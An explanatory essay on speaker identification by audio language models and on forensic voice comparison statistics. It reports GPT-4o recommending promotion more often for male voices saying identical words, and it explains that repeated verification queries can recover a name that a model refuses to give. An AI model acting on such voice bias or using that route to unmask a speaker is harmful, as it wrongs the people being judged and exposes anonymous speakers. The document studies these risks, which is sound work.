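# Should General-Purpose Audio Models Refuse to Identify Who Is Speaking?

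## Speaker identification and the question of refusal

Speaker identification means saying who is speaking in a recording. Software built only to compare voices can attempt it, and so can general-purpose audio models, which are language models that take sound as input and answer open-ended requests about it. A user can give such a model a recording and ask for a summary, a translation or the speaker's name. Some developers train their models to decline the last request. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report, describes training GPT-4o to refuse requests to name someone from their voice alone.

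Whether models ought to refuse depends on what the user wants to know, and "whose voice is this?" is a vague request.

### What the user may be asking

Suppose a tenant has a recording of a residents' meeting and asks an audio model who is speaking. If she has no idea who it is and wants a name if any fits, the task is open-set identification, in which the speaker may not be on the list of candidates. If she knows that only Ana, Ben, Carla and Deniz were in the room and wants to know which of them is speaking, the task is closed-set identification.

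Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, set out how software does this. The system first stores a sample of each known person's voice, a step that engineers call enrolment. With K people enrolled, it compares the new recording x with each stored sample xₖ, computes a similarity score f(xₖ, x), and returns the person with the highest score:

k* = arg max f(xₖ, x), for k = 1, …, K

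This rule always returns one of the four, even if Deniz's cousin came in his place and did the talking. An open-set system therefore also checks the best score against a threshold and returns "nobody on the list" when the score falls below it.

A general-purpose model given only a clip and a question has no list of enrolled speakers. Any name it gives based on the voice presumably comes from voices in its training data, where people with many public recordings are overrepresented. Nobody can list the people whose voices the model can recognise, so neither the tenant nor the model's maker can easily tell whether the right answer was available.

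Perhaps the tenant has a second recording, a rude voicemail, and wants to know whether the same man left it. Deciding whether two recordings come from the same person is called speaker verification. The system computes one similarity score and compares it with a threshold. When an expert makes this comparison for an investigation or a court, it is called forensic voice comparison. Bai and Zhang point out that verification is open-set identification with K = 1. Repeated verification can also identify a speaker, which matters for refusal. A user with a labelled clip of each neighbour can ask "same speaker?" once per neighbour and end up with a name that the model never produced.

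General-purpose models accept questions about who is speaking in ordinary language. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) tested this by putting two clips into a single prompt and asking the model whether the speaker was the same, with a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt also told the model to consider accent, gender and the melody of the speech, and most of the models described those qualities in their answers. So a request to compare two voices can also return a description of the speakers.

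The tenant might only want the minutes to show where one speaker stops and the next begins. Diarization does that by splitting a recording into "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, without naming anyone. It needs no enrolment, and the software has to work out how many people are talking. Going from diarization to identification takes little extra work. OpenAI offers developers a transcription model, due to shut down in February 2027, that labels each segment with a speaker and a start and end time. If a developer adds up to four named reference clips of two to ten seconds each, the model matches segments to those people.

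She might also settle for a description, such as "an older woman with a Scottish accent". Guessing traits like these narrows down who the speaker could be without naming anyone. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), from a US body that drafts forensic standards, separates group-level traits, such as regional accent, age and sex, from individual ones. Group-level traits are most useful for ruling people out. If two recordings contain different regional accents, they probably come from two people, since few people can speak in both.

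Finally, someone may say the speaker's name. If a person opens with "this is John speaking", a listener can identify him without recognizing his voice. *Identifying Speakers in Dialogue Transcripts* (Nguyen, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this for radio and television interviews using text alone. The program starts from a diarized transcript, finds each personal name in it, and estimates whether the name belongs to the person speaking, the person before or the person after. For example, "What have you learned, Joe?" suggests that the next speaker is Joe. The method works only when somebody says the speaker's name, which was true for 71 of the 106 speakers in the test set.

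Identifying a speaker can also be confused with identifying who wrote the words. If a schoolchild recites "four score and seven years ago", the answer "Abraham Lincoln" names the author of the speech, not the person speaking. OpenAI wants its model to give that answer because it assumes the user is asking about the quotation.

These routes are hard to tell apart from the answer alone. "That's Ben" could come from Ben's voice, from a neighbour saying "thanks, Ben", or from a guess that the man complaining about the boiler must be the one who always does. Any test of voice recognition therefore has to remove the other routes first. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models...* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did so for GPT-4o. The study collected 150 clips of each of twelve public figures, all from videos that appeared after the model's training data ended. It then excluded every clip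 whose speaker the model could name from a transcript, leaving only clips in which the words alone had not been enough.

### Transcript or sound

Some products cannot use the speaker's voice, because their language model never receives it. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and the language model gets only the text. In an end-to-end model, an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, which go into the language model alongside the words of the user's request. ChatGPT's early voice mode was a cascade, as He and colleagues note, and many newer systems are end-to-end.

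In a cascade, the language model receives only a transcript, which does not record the speaker's pitch or timbre. If Ana and Carla read out the same sentence, a good recogniser produces the same text for both, so the model cannot tell them apart. In other conversations, it can still use clues such as word choice or a name that somebody mentions.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows that the sound of a voice can change an end-to-end model's answers even when it shouldn't. They had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o each time whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. The words were identical, so only the voice could have produced this gap, and a cascade would have received the same text each time. The gap shrank or vanished in some other versions of the test, so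 the size of the bias is uncertain.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for trait guessing in *HearSay Benchmark*. They asked thirteen models about eight traits, including age, accent and income, first using recordings of real people and then using transcripts. The best model for each trait beat random guessing on most traits when given the recordings, but accuracy fell below random guessing with transcripts. This can happen because the scoring counts a refusal as a miss, so a model that declines to guess a stranger's weight from a few sentences of text scores worse than one that guesses at random.

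One qualification is that a model can receive the sound without making use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared end-to-end models with cascades, pairing three of them with cascades built on the same language model. When sorting news stories by topic, which requires only the words, Ultravox agreed almost completely with its matching cascade, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The open-weight models did worse than a cascade at recognising emotion in television dialogue, even though the sound should have helped. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a clear benefit, in detecting sarcasm (68% correct against 60%). Billa did not test speaker recognition, and these models are well behind the current ones, but the results are a reason to measure what a model does with a voice rather than infer it from the design.

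General-purpose audio encoders seem to capture information about the speaker, although nobody designed them to. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) found substantial speaker information in the numerical representations these encoders produce, though the amount varied a good deal from one encoder to another.

The other qualification is that training a language model to refuse affects only that model's answers, so a separate voice-matching program in the same product could still identify speakers. A cascade can include a program that recognises voices and writes names into the transcript, and the language model will then repeat them. Mixed designs also exist, such as GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026. It takes in speech while it is producing speech and can pass harder reasoning to other models, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences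 with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

### What a voice carries

Voices differ partly because of anatomy. The length of the vocal folds affects how fast they vibrate, and so how high the voice sounds. The length of the vocal tract, from the larynx to the lips, affects its resonances, which phoneticians call formants. The other differences come from habit, such as accent, rhythm, how melodically someone talks, where they pause and how often they say "um". *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the phonetician Francis Nolan's terms for this, in which anatomy sets "constraints" and speakers make "choices" within them.

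Recognising a speaker is difficult because the features that help identify a voice also carry the message. Pitch varies with intonation, and formants distinguish one vowel from another. OSAC describes examiners averaging both over long stretches of speech so that the particular words matter less, but a four-second clip contains little speech to average.

The same person also sounds different from one day to the next. Yang and colleagues review a large literature on this:

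- Emotion changes pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Mental strain does too: in a flight simulator, people under a heavier load spoke higher and louder, with a narrower range of pitch.
- Tiredness, dehydration and respiratory infections affect the vocal folds and the breathing that drives them.
- People speak differently to a baby, over background noise, or when reading aloud than they do in casual talk.
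- Age changes the larynx, and social life changes the accent. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels shifted noticeably between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those around 1970.
- Speakers can alter a voice on purpose, through training or as a disguise, by whispering, going into falsetto or putting on an accent.

Recording a voice changes it further. A telephone line, a different microphone or a speaker on the far side of the room can remove some of the detail that distinguishes one person from another. Software does not filter all this out. Programs that compare voices usually reduce each recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for recordings of the same person. But researchers who probed one widely used kind of embedding found that it also contained some information about the words spoken, the channel and the length of the clip.

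Yang and colleagues conclude that a speaker's voice is better thought of as a range of sounds than as a single point. Two people's ranges may overlap, so recordings of different people can sound alike, and recordings of the same person can sound different. A feature helps to identify people only if it varies more between them than within each person's speech, under the conditions of the available recordings. Yang and colleagues therefore reject the word "voiceprint", which likens the voice to a fingerprint.

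### Two worries

One worry behind refusal is that the model will name the wrong person, who might then be blamed for a threat someone else made. The other is that it will correctly name a person who had reason to expect anonymity. OpenAI gives the second reason for its refusal, citing surveillance and privacy, particularly for private individuals and for obscure recordings of public ones. It also raises inaccuracy in the same document, but under a separate heading about guessing a speaker's traits.

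People often conflate the danger of wrong identifications with the danger of correct ones, but the two call for different evidence. To judge the danger of wrong identifications, we need to know how often the model errs on recordings like those users will upload, including recordings of people it has no way of knowing. We also need to know whether the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy, and whether users believe that confidence. The danger of correct identifications depends on the model's accuracy, but also on who would ask, about whom, what they would do with the answer, and whether they could get it just as easily from other software. Background speakers are also at risk, and they may not know that a recording exists. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats their exposure as a privacy risk distinct from exposure of the main speaker.

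As models get better at identifying speakers, false accusations become rarer, though users may trust the remaining ones more, and the models become more useful for surveillance. People who support refusal only because current models make mistakes should therefore be ready to drop it once the mistakes stop, while those who support it to protect anonymity should want it more as models improve.

How much either worry matters depends on the user's task. If the four tenants each supplied a clip so that the minutes could name them, they want to be identified, and Ben can easily correct a wrong name. Diarization doesn't name anyone, so it can't get a name wrong. Verification is harder to classify because it looks harmless but can do harm. Suppose a manager uploads an anonymous complaint and one employee's voicemail, and the model answers "same speaker". If the answer is right, it exposes the complainant,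 and if it is wrong, the manager blames somebody who never complained.

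## From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

The manager who uploaded an anonymous complaint and an employee's voicemail wanted a yes or no answer. A forensic examiner who follows current recommendations would instead estimate the likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one person speaks in both recordings than if two different people do. Whoever weighs the rest of the evidence decides what to conclude from the LR.

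Examiners developed the method for criminal cases, where they compare a questioned recording, of an unknown person, with a known recording, of the suspect. According to *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020), the questioned recording is usually a call to a call centre, an intercepted call or a covert recording, and the known recording is usually a police interview. The two were usually made under different conditions, often months apart.

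Suppose a man phones a company and threatens its staff. The police suspect a former employee and have a recorded interview with him.

### Two propositions and a population

The examiner starts with two statements that cannot both be true: the suspect made the call, or somebody else did. She then has to define the relevant population, which is the group the caller would have come from if he were not the suspect. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* that this group can be very large, small or a single person. Morrison and Enzinger (2019) suggest in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* defining it by things that anyone can hear on the questioned recording and that neither side is likely to dispute, usually sex, language and broad accent. For the threatening call, this might give "adult men who speak English with a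 Scottish accent".

Using the wrong population can produce a large but meaningless LR. Morrison and Enzinger imagine a caller and a suspect who both speak at about 120 hertz (vibrations of the vocal folds per second), an ordinary pitch for a man. If the examiner mistakenly compares them with a sample of women, 120 hertz looks rare, and the match looks like strong evidence. But the examiner has then estimated how probable the pitch would be if a woman had made the call, and nobody has suggested that a woman did.

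The relevant population is sometimes harder to choose. If the only realistic alternative to the suspect is his brother, the court needs to know how alike the brothers sound, which a sample of Scottish men can't show. Two competent examiners can choose different populations and get different LRs from the same pair of recordings.

### Similarity and typicality

The examiner needs to know how similar the two voices are and how typical their shared features are of the relevant population. If both voices have a pitch of 120 hertz, the match is weak evidence that the same man is speaking in both recordings, because many men speak at that pitch. A match at 70 hertz is stronger evidence, because few men have voices that low.

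Morrison and Enzinger show the effect with simulated pitch data, from 100 recordings of a suspect and 1,000 of other men. The caller's average pitch is 99 hertz. They fit one bell curve to the suspect's recordings and another to the other men's. At 99 hertz, the suspect's curve is 3.12 times as high as the other men's, so the likelihood ratio is 3.12. They then shift the other men's average up by 10 hertz, which makes 99 hertz rarer among them. The caller and the suspect are as alike as before, but the ratio rises to 6.68. When they shift the average down by 10 hertz instead, 99 hertz becomes more common among the other men and the ratio falls to 1.88.

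The ratio they calculate is the LR:

LR = p(E | same speaker) / p(E | different speakers)

Here E is the evidence (the measured properties of the voices), and the vertical bar means "given that". The top of the fraction reflects similarity, and the bottom reflects typicality. An LR above 1 supports the proposition that one person made both recordings, an LR below 1 supports the proposition that different people made them, and an LR of 1 supports neither. An LR of 1/1,000 supports the second proposition as strongly as an LR of 1,000 supports the first.

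The likelihood ratio also depends on how the examiner models the data. When Morrison and Enzinger sorted the same simulated pitches into bands instead of fitting curves, they got 5.45 with bands 10 hertz wide and 3.00 with bands 1 hertz wide.

### From sound to score

Pitch alone separates speakers poorly, so modern systems use far more of the sound. The examiner first removes silence, noise and other people's speech from each recording. Software then divides the remaining speech into overlapping windows of about 20 milliseconds, roughly a hundred per second, and describes the sound in each with a few dozen numbers. A neural network condenses these numbers into one speaker embedding for the whole recording. Engineers train the network to tell a set of speakers apart, then discard its final output and take the embedding from one of its inner layers. Yang and colleagues stress that an embedding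 depends on the engineers' choice of training speakers, network design and training goal.

The system next compares the two embeddings to compute a score. A simple method measures the angle between them, which captures only similarity. Forensic systems commonly use a statistical model called probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which estimates how much embeddings vary between speakers and how much they vary between recordings of the same speaker. Two embeddings that share an unusual feature can therefore score higher than two that share an ordinary one. Under the 2021 consensus, scores should take account of typicality as well as similarity, as these do.

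The output of PLDA would be an LR if embeddings followed the bell curves that the model assumes. They don't, so the number can't be read directly as an LR. A bank can still use it to check customers' voices, because it only needs a threshold for letting people in, but a court needs the size of the number to reflect the strength of the evidence.

### Calibration and a worked example

Calibration turns the score into a usable LR. The examiner collects many pairs of recordings, some known to come from the same speaker and some from different speakers. In each pair, one recording should resemble the threatening call and the other the police interview. She then scores every pair with the system.

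Suppose the same-speaker scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the different-speaker scores a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The height of each curve at a score s is proportional to exp(−(s − mean)²/2), so the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two heights is

ln LR = [s² − (s − 2)²] / 2 = 2s − 2

The call and the interview get a score of 3, so ln LR is 4 and the LR is e⁴, or about 55. Dividing the height of the same-speaker curve at 3 (0.242) by the height of the different-speaker curve (0.0044) gives the same result. A score of 1, halfway between the means, gives an LR of 1. A score of 0 gives about 1/7, which is modest evidence that the suspect did not make the call.

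*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) gives the general rule. The slope is the difference between the two means divided by the variance, and the offset is minus the slope times the midpoint between the means. The paper also defines a well-calibrated system as one for which "the LR of the LR is the LR". In such a system, an LR of 55 occurs 55 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs, which anyone can check with a set of pairs whose speakers are known.

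Real scores seldom follow bell curves so neatly. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer found that their rule worked about as well as the standard method on telephone recordings, but they do not recommend it in general because it is likely to fail when the scores do not follow bell curves. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) gives an example of that failure, using simulations where the true LRs were known. The different-speaker scores were much more spread out than the same-speaker scores, and the bell-curve method pushed nearly every LR towards 1. Practitioners more often use logistic regression, which finds the slope and offset directly from the known pairs without first fitting a curve to each group.

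The calibration recordings matter at least as much as the formula. Suppose the examiner calibrated on clean recordings, but the threatening call came over a bad line, where same-speaker scores centre on 1 instead of 2. The correct conversion would then be ln LR = s − 0.5, and a score of 3 would give an LR of about 12. By reporting 55, she would overstate the evidence more than fourfold, even though the software worked as designed and her arithmetic was correct.

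Vergeer (2026) argues in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* that calibration also has a drawback. Once the system has reduced two voices to one score, the LR describes how often that score occurs and no longer compares the voices' similarity with their typicality. Vergeer wants models that output calibrated LRs directly, and has trained one on measurements of glass fragments. It beat earlier models of its kind but did worse, by a factor of about 1.5, than a system that calibrates afterwards. For now, calibrating afterwards seems the better practical choice, and Vergeer's point is mainly a reason to start from a score that uses as much of the voice as possible.

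### What the likelihood ratio does not tell the court

An LR of 55 does not mean that the suspect probably made the call. To get from the LR to a probability, the court also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that the suspect was the caller before anyone considered the voice evidence. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

Morrison and Enzinger explain prior odds with an island of 101 people, one of whom is the defendant. Before hearing any evidence, a juror might think the defendant is as likely to be the speaker as anyone else on the island, which gives odds of 1 to 100. If the speaker is plainly a man, and half of the other islanders are men, the odds become 1 to 50. A careful examiner leaves this step to the juror. She compares the defendant only with other men, so her LR does not include the speaker's sex and the juror can take it into account without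 counting it twice.

The worked example gives very different answers depending on the prior:

| Before the voice evidence | Prior odds | Posterior odds with an LR of 55 | Probability that the suspect spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect is as likely as not to be the caller | 1 to 1 | 55 to 1 | about 98% |
| He is one of 101 equally likely people | 1 to 100 | about 1 to 2 | about 35% |
| He has a chance of 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | about 1 to 18 | about 5% |

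The prosecutor's fallacy is to read the LR as though it were the last column. It turns "the evidence is 55 times more probable if the suspect spoke" into "it is 55 times more probable that the suspect spoke", which is true only when the prior odds are even. If 1,000 men could have made the call, 999 of them did not. Each of those men is 55 times less likely than the caller to produce a score of 3, but because there are 999 of them, a score of 3 is about 18 times as likely to come from one of them as from the caller.

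Specialists make this mistake too. OSAC explains the LR with an example from a textbook by the phonetician Phil Rose. The example supposes that, of the pairs of recordings with a certain high degree of similarity, 80% come from the same speaker and 10% from different speakers, and it divides 80 by 10 to get an LR of 8. But the share of similar pairs that come from the same speaker is a posterior probability, and the two shares should add up to 100%. The calculation works only if 80% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs are that similar. The two versions sound almost the same, which helps explain why courts get this wrong.

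The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss an LR because it is close to 1. But three independent pieces of evidence about the same two propositions, each with an LR of 5, have a combined LR of 125.

### Scoring the system with Cllr

To test a system, an examiner gives it pairs whose answer she knows and looks at the LRs it returns. She could count an error whenever a different-speaker pair gets an LR above 1. But this treats an LR of 1.1 and an LR of 1,000 as equally bad, when 1,000 would mislead a jury far more. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

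Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over the Nₛ same-speaker pairs and the second over the N_d different-speaker pairs. A different-speaker pair with an LR of 1.1 has a penalty of about 1.07, and one with an LR of 1,000 has a penalty of nearly 10. A same-speaker pair with an LR of 1,000 has a penalty near 0. A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0, while a system that always outputs an LR of 1 has a Cllr of exactly 1, because it never gives the court any information.

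Cllr rises when a system separates speakers poorly and when it overstates or understates the strength of the evidence. The equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent, measures only how well the system separates speakers. In the worked example, the EER is about 16% and the Cllr about 0.51. If the system squared all its LRs, a score of 3 would produce an LR of about 3,000 instead of 55. The EER would stay at 16% because the pairs would keep the same order, but the Cllr would rise to about 0.62. If the system raised each LR to the fifth power, the Cllr would be about 1.26, and the court would do better to ignore the system.

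*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024) concludes that it is unclear how low a Cllr between 0 and 1 must be to count as "good". One reason is that the value depends on the test recordings as well as the system. Vergeer cites a Cllr of 0.163 for speaker embeddings from men recorded under matching conditions, presumably an easier test than a typical case.

### Ways of reporting the result

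Many examiners do not report an LR. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey that Morrison and Enzinger summarise, 44 law-enforcement agencies said they could compare voices. The table shows how many of them used each reporting format and how an examiner might word the result of the worked example in each. Some agencies used more than one format.

| Format | Possible wording | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Identification", or "inconclusive" from a more cautious examiner | 22 |
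| Numerical LR | "The evidence is about 55 times more probable if the suspect made the call than if another man from the relevant population did" | 10 |
| Verbal LR | "The evidence is more probable if the suspect made the call than if another man did" | 9 |
| Verbal posterior probability | "Probable identification" | 4 |
| Numerical posterior probability | "There is a 98% probability that the suspect made the call" | 3 |
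| UK framework | "The voices are consistent, and the shared features are distinctive" | 3 |

The most common format is a verdict of identified, excluded or inconclusive, and it is also the hardest to defend. Morrison and Enzinger argue that an examiner who declares an identification is claiming to be certain, and therefore infallible. No other evidence could then matter, because a probability of 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which even an alibi could not reduce. The examiner has also made a decision that belongs to the judge or jury. A verdict is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the case was borderline or overwhelming. Yang and colleagues describe a softer version used by Chinese police, which adds "towards identification" and "towards exclusion" to make five possible conclusions. This shows some gradation, but the examiner still judges who spoke.

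An examiner cannot calculate a posterior probability without a prior, and the prior depends on evidence that has nothing to do with voices. If she makes up a prior, two examiners with identical findings can report different probabilities. If she bases it on the police file, the jury hears the same evidence twice, once directly and once through her probability, and knowing the file may bias her judgement of the voices. She could state her prior so that others can work back to the likelihood ratio, but then she might as well report the likelihood ratio.

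This objection also applies to general-purpose audio models. If a model answers "same speaker" with a confidence of 90 out of 100, the number looks like a posterior probability, but nobody knows what prior or what population of other speakers it is based on. A developer could treat the number as a raw score and convert it to an LR by calibrating it on pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, as with any other system. That LR would be valid only for recordings like the ones used in the calibration.

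Verbal scales replace the number with a phrase. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives one, adapted from European guidelines, that uses "moderate support" for LRs from 10 to 100, "moderately strong support" from 100 to 1,000 and "strong support" from 1,000 to 10,000. Such phrases suit examiners who rely on trained judgement and have no statistical model. But the boundaries are arbitrary, so LRs of 99 and 101 get different labels, while 10,000 and 900,000 get the same one. Different scales also use different words, and people vary widely in what they take the words to mean. In some experiments, people treated "weak or limited" support for a proposition as a reason to doubt it.

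British practitioners tried another approach in 2007. They judged first whether the voices were consistent and then how distinctive the shared features were. These two judgements roughly correspond to similarity and typicality. But examiners made them on separate informal scales, and there was no correct way to combine them with each other or with the rest of the evidence. The framework's lead authors abandoned it in 2015.

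Numerical LRs have critics too. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an LR as subjective because it depends on the information and assumptions behind the two probabilities. That criticism is fair, as the choice of population shows. But the other formats depend on the same choices and make them harder for a court to see.

Another objection is that juries may not understand LRs, but the evidence on this is thin. Morrison, Bali and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested how lay people understand LRs, and could not say which format works best. None of the studies tested phrases that keep the form of an LR ("more probable if A than if B"). People usually gave more weight to larger LRs, but possibly only when the LRs being compared fell on either side of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, many listeners do little more than sort evidence into weak and strong, and an examiner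 who reports an LR of 55 rather than 12 may tell them nothing extra.

The numerical LR is the only one of these formats that keeps the examiner's finding separate from the other evidence and that others can check against known pairs. It is still unclear whether jurors use it correctly, and the worked example suggests they need to see how the same LR changes different priors.

### What has to happen before a result is used

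The 2021 consensus sets out how to decide whether a system is good enough for a particular case. Twenty researchers and practitioners wrote or endorsed it. It is a set of recommendations without legal force, for systems that produce numerical LRs from measurements and statistical models. Applied to the threatening call, the procedure is as follows:

1. The examiner tells the court which two propositions she compared, which population she chose, and what she understands the conditions of both recordings to be.
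2. She calibrates the system on recordings that represent that population and resemble both the call and the interview.
3. She tests the calibrated system on further pairs of the same kind, without giving it the answers. The test must include enough speakers, and none of them may have helped to train or calibrate the system, because testing on familiar speakers makes a system look better than it is.
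4. She reports the Cllr along with a Tippett plot, a graph of all the LRs from the test that shows how often and how badly the system misled.
5. She checks the LR for the case against the ones from the test. If the test produced LRs between 1/1,000 and 100, and the case produces 10,000, she should suspect a mistake.

She can rely on an earlier test if it used sufficiently similar recordings. But if no suitable test exists and she cannot run one, she should stop before comparing the voices. She should also stop if the test shows that the system is poorly calibrated.

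The consensus is more lenient about how well the system must separate speakers. It sets the only pass mark for Cllr at 1, so a system with a Cllr of 0.9 is acceptable if it is well calibrated. Its reasoning is that such a system mostly returns LRs close to 1, which are weak evidence but still have some value in combination with other evidence. This is sound as long as the calibration holds, because a weak system that reports weak evidence does not mislead anyone. But a Cllr below 1 does not prove good calibration. The system that squared its LRs had a Cllr of only 0.62, yet it reported an LR of 3,000 where it should have reported 55. Under the consensus, examiners should therefore also look for signs of bias in the Tippett plot.

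The weakest part of the procedure is deciding whether the test recordings resemble the case closely enough. According to the consensus, this is a subjective judgement, and the examiner should say so in court and describe the recordings she used, so that another expert can disagree. Making the judgement before she has seen the LR leaves less room for bias. She can still choose recordings that are too clean or a population that is too broad, and the bad phone line in the worked example shows how much that can change the result.

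Not everyone has adopted this approach. OSAC's 2024 guide does not favour any one method or reporting format. The ISO (2025) standard for interpreting forensic findings covers opinions based directly on human judgement as well as those from statistical models. The consensus covers only evidence meant for court, not investigative uses such as deciding whom to question, where a voice comparison can do harm without a judge or opposing expert ever examining it.

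## How often voice comparisons go wrong

A voice comparison can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the system treats two people as the same speaker. In a missed match, it treats one person as two speakers. Changing the system's threshold for a match reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

In the worked example, the equal error rate (EER) of about 16% comes from a threshold of 1, halfway between the different-speaker mean of 0 and the same-speaker mean of 2. A different-speaker pair causes a false match there if it scores more than one standard deviation above its mean, and 15.9% of a bell curve lies that far out. A same-speaker pair causes a missed match if it scores more than one standard deviation below its mean, which also happens 15.9% of the time. Other thresholds give other rates:

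| Threshold | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |

The EER is handy for ranking systems, but its threshold is often a bad one to use, because different-speaker pairs usually far outnumber same-speaker pairs. For *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022), NIST, which has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, scored systems as if the target speaker were talking in only 1% or 5% of comparisons. At 1%, there are 99 different-speaker comparisons for every same-speaker one, so a system's weighted error is its missed-match rate plus 99 times its false-match rate. A system that always answers "different speakers" has a weighted error of 1. The worked example has a weighted error of about 16 with its threshold at 1. Its best threshold is about 3.3, where it misses 90% of true matches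 and still has a weighted error of 0.95. So if a tenant compared the rude voicemail with a hundred neighbours' voices, a system with an EER of 16% would be barely better than no system.

Another weakness, which Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) point out in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, is that testers find the equal-error threshold after they know the answers. Anyone using the system on a real recording has to set the threshold in advance and may set it badly.

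### Why a benchmark EER does not carry over to a case

Published EERs can be very low. Yang and colleagues cite EERs of 0.87% for a 2020 system and 0.39% for a 2024 system on VoxCeleb, a widely used benchmark of clips from YouTube videos. The baseline system in *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (2021) had an EER between 4.4% and 4.7% on telephone conversations, roughly ten times that of the 2024 system. NIST kept its system simple, so the use of telephone recordings explains only part of the gap, but an EER is still hard to interpret without knowing which recordings were used to measure it.

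Error rates depend on the choice of pairs as well as the sound quality. A benchmark usually includes many different-speaker pairs that nobody would confuse, while police tend to send an examiner two recordings because somebody already thinks they sound alike. Suppose that in the worked example police submit only pairs that score above 0, which removes the easiest half of the different-speaker pairs. With the same software and the threshold still at 1, the false-match rate among the remaining pairs is 32% instead of 16%.

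An average also hides differences between people. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of four generations of software in which some speakers stayed hard to recognise even as the average improved. These speakers face a higher risk of error than the published average, and probably don't know it.

Finally, error rates depend on whether the system or examiner may decline to answer. In a large 1972 study of examiners who compared spectrograms by eye, researchers estimated that allowing "no opinion" would have cut false identifications from about 6% to 2%, but examiners would then have decided only 74% of the comparisons.

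### Tests under casework conditions

The best-known shared test that uses recordings like those in real cases is forensic_eval_01, which is modeled on an Australian case. Each questioned recording imitates a 46-second landline call with people talking in the background, saved in a compressed format. Each known recording imitates a two-minute interview in an echoing room with a ventilation system running. The test has 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs, drawn from 61 men with Australian accents who were recorded on occasions about a week or more apart. Several teams tested their systems on it between 2016 and 2019, and the best system had a Cllr of 0.208, where 0 is perfect and 1 is useless.

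Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, equalled that result with E3FS3, a system developed at Aston University in the UK. They then prepared it for a case in which an unknown woman had phoned call centres from a mobile phone. They passed high-quality recordings of 108 Australian women through simulations of the telephone network and of three codecs, which are methods of compressing speech. Only one of the codecs matched the known recordings in the case. They also cut the questioned speech to ten lengths, from 5 seconds to 3 minutes. Each combination of codec and length gave 108 same-speaker pairs and 11,556 different-speaker pairs. They ran the same test on 78 men.

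This table gives the range of Cllr across the three codecs for five of the ten lengths:

| Questioned speech | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.33–0.38 | 0.37–0.46 |
| 10 seconds | 0.16–0.25 | 0.24–0.35 |
| 30 seconds | 0.09–0.10 | 0.12–0.15 |
| 60 seconds | 0.07–0.09 | 0.11–0.12 |
| 180 seconds | 0.06–0.08 | 0.07–0.10 |

The length of the speech sample made a large difference up to about 30 seconds and very little after 60 to 90 seconds. With 5 seconds of speech, the results supported likelihood ratios in the hundreds but not far beyond, and with 30 seconds they supported ratios in the thousands in favour of the same speaker.

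Codec mismatch mattered less than one might expect, since the matching codec did not consistently give the best results. Noise and echo may matter more. With 45 seconds of speech, the men's recordings gave a Cllr between 0.06 and 0.12, compared with 0.208 for the men in forensic_eval_01, who spoke for about as long. Weber and colleagues think the likely reason is the worse recording conditions in forensic_eval_01.

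These are good results, but they depend on a lot of human work. Three practitioners marked and checked the speech in the case recordings by hand. They left out passages where the sound was distorted, another voice overlapped, or the speaker sounded agitated or raised her voice. They rejected some questioned recordings because the quality was too poor. A general-purpose audio model that receives a clip from a user's phone gets none of this preparation, so its error rate has to come from its own tests.

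The test recordings add uncertainty because examiners seldom have many speakers who match the case. Wang and Hughes (2024), in *Balancing validity and reliability as a function of sampling variability in forensic voice comparison*, simulated scores from three generations of software and varied the number of speakers. The newest generation was the most accurate overall, but with few speakers, its LRs could vary more between samples of speakers than those of older systems. A good system separates same-speaker and different-speaker scores widely, which leaves few test scores in between. The calibration then has to extrapolate across that gap, so the result can change with the speakers sampled. Wang and Hughes therefore argue that consistency deserves at least as much attention as accuracy. A court that sees only a low Cllr would not learn how much the LR in its case might have changed with another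 sample.

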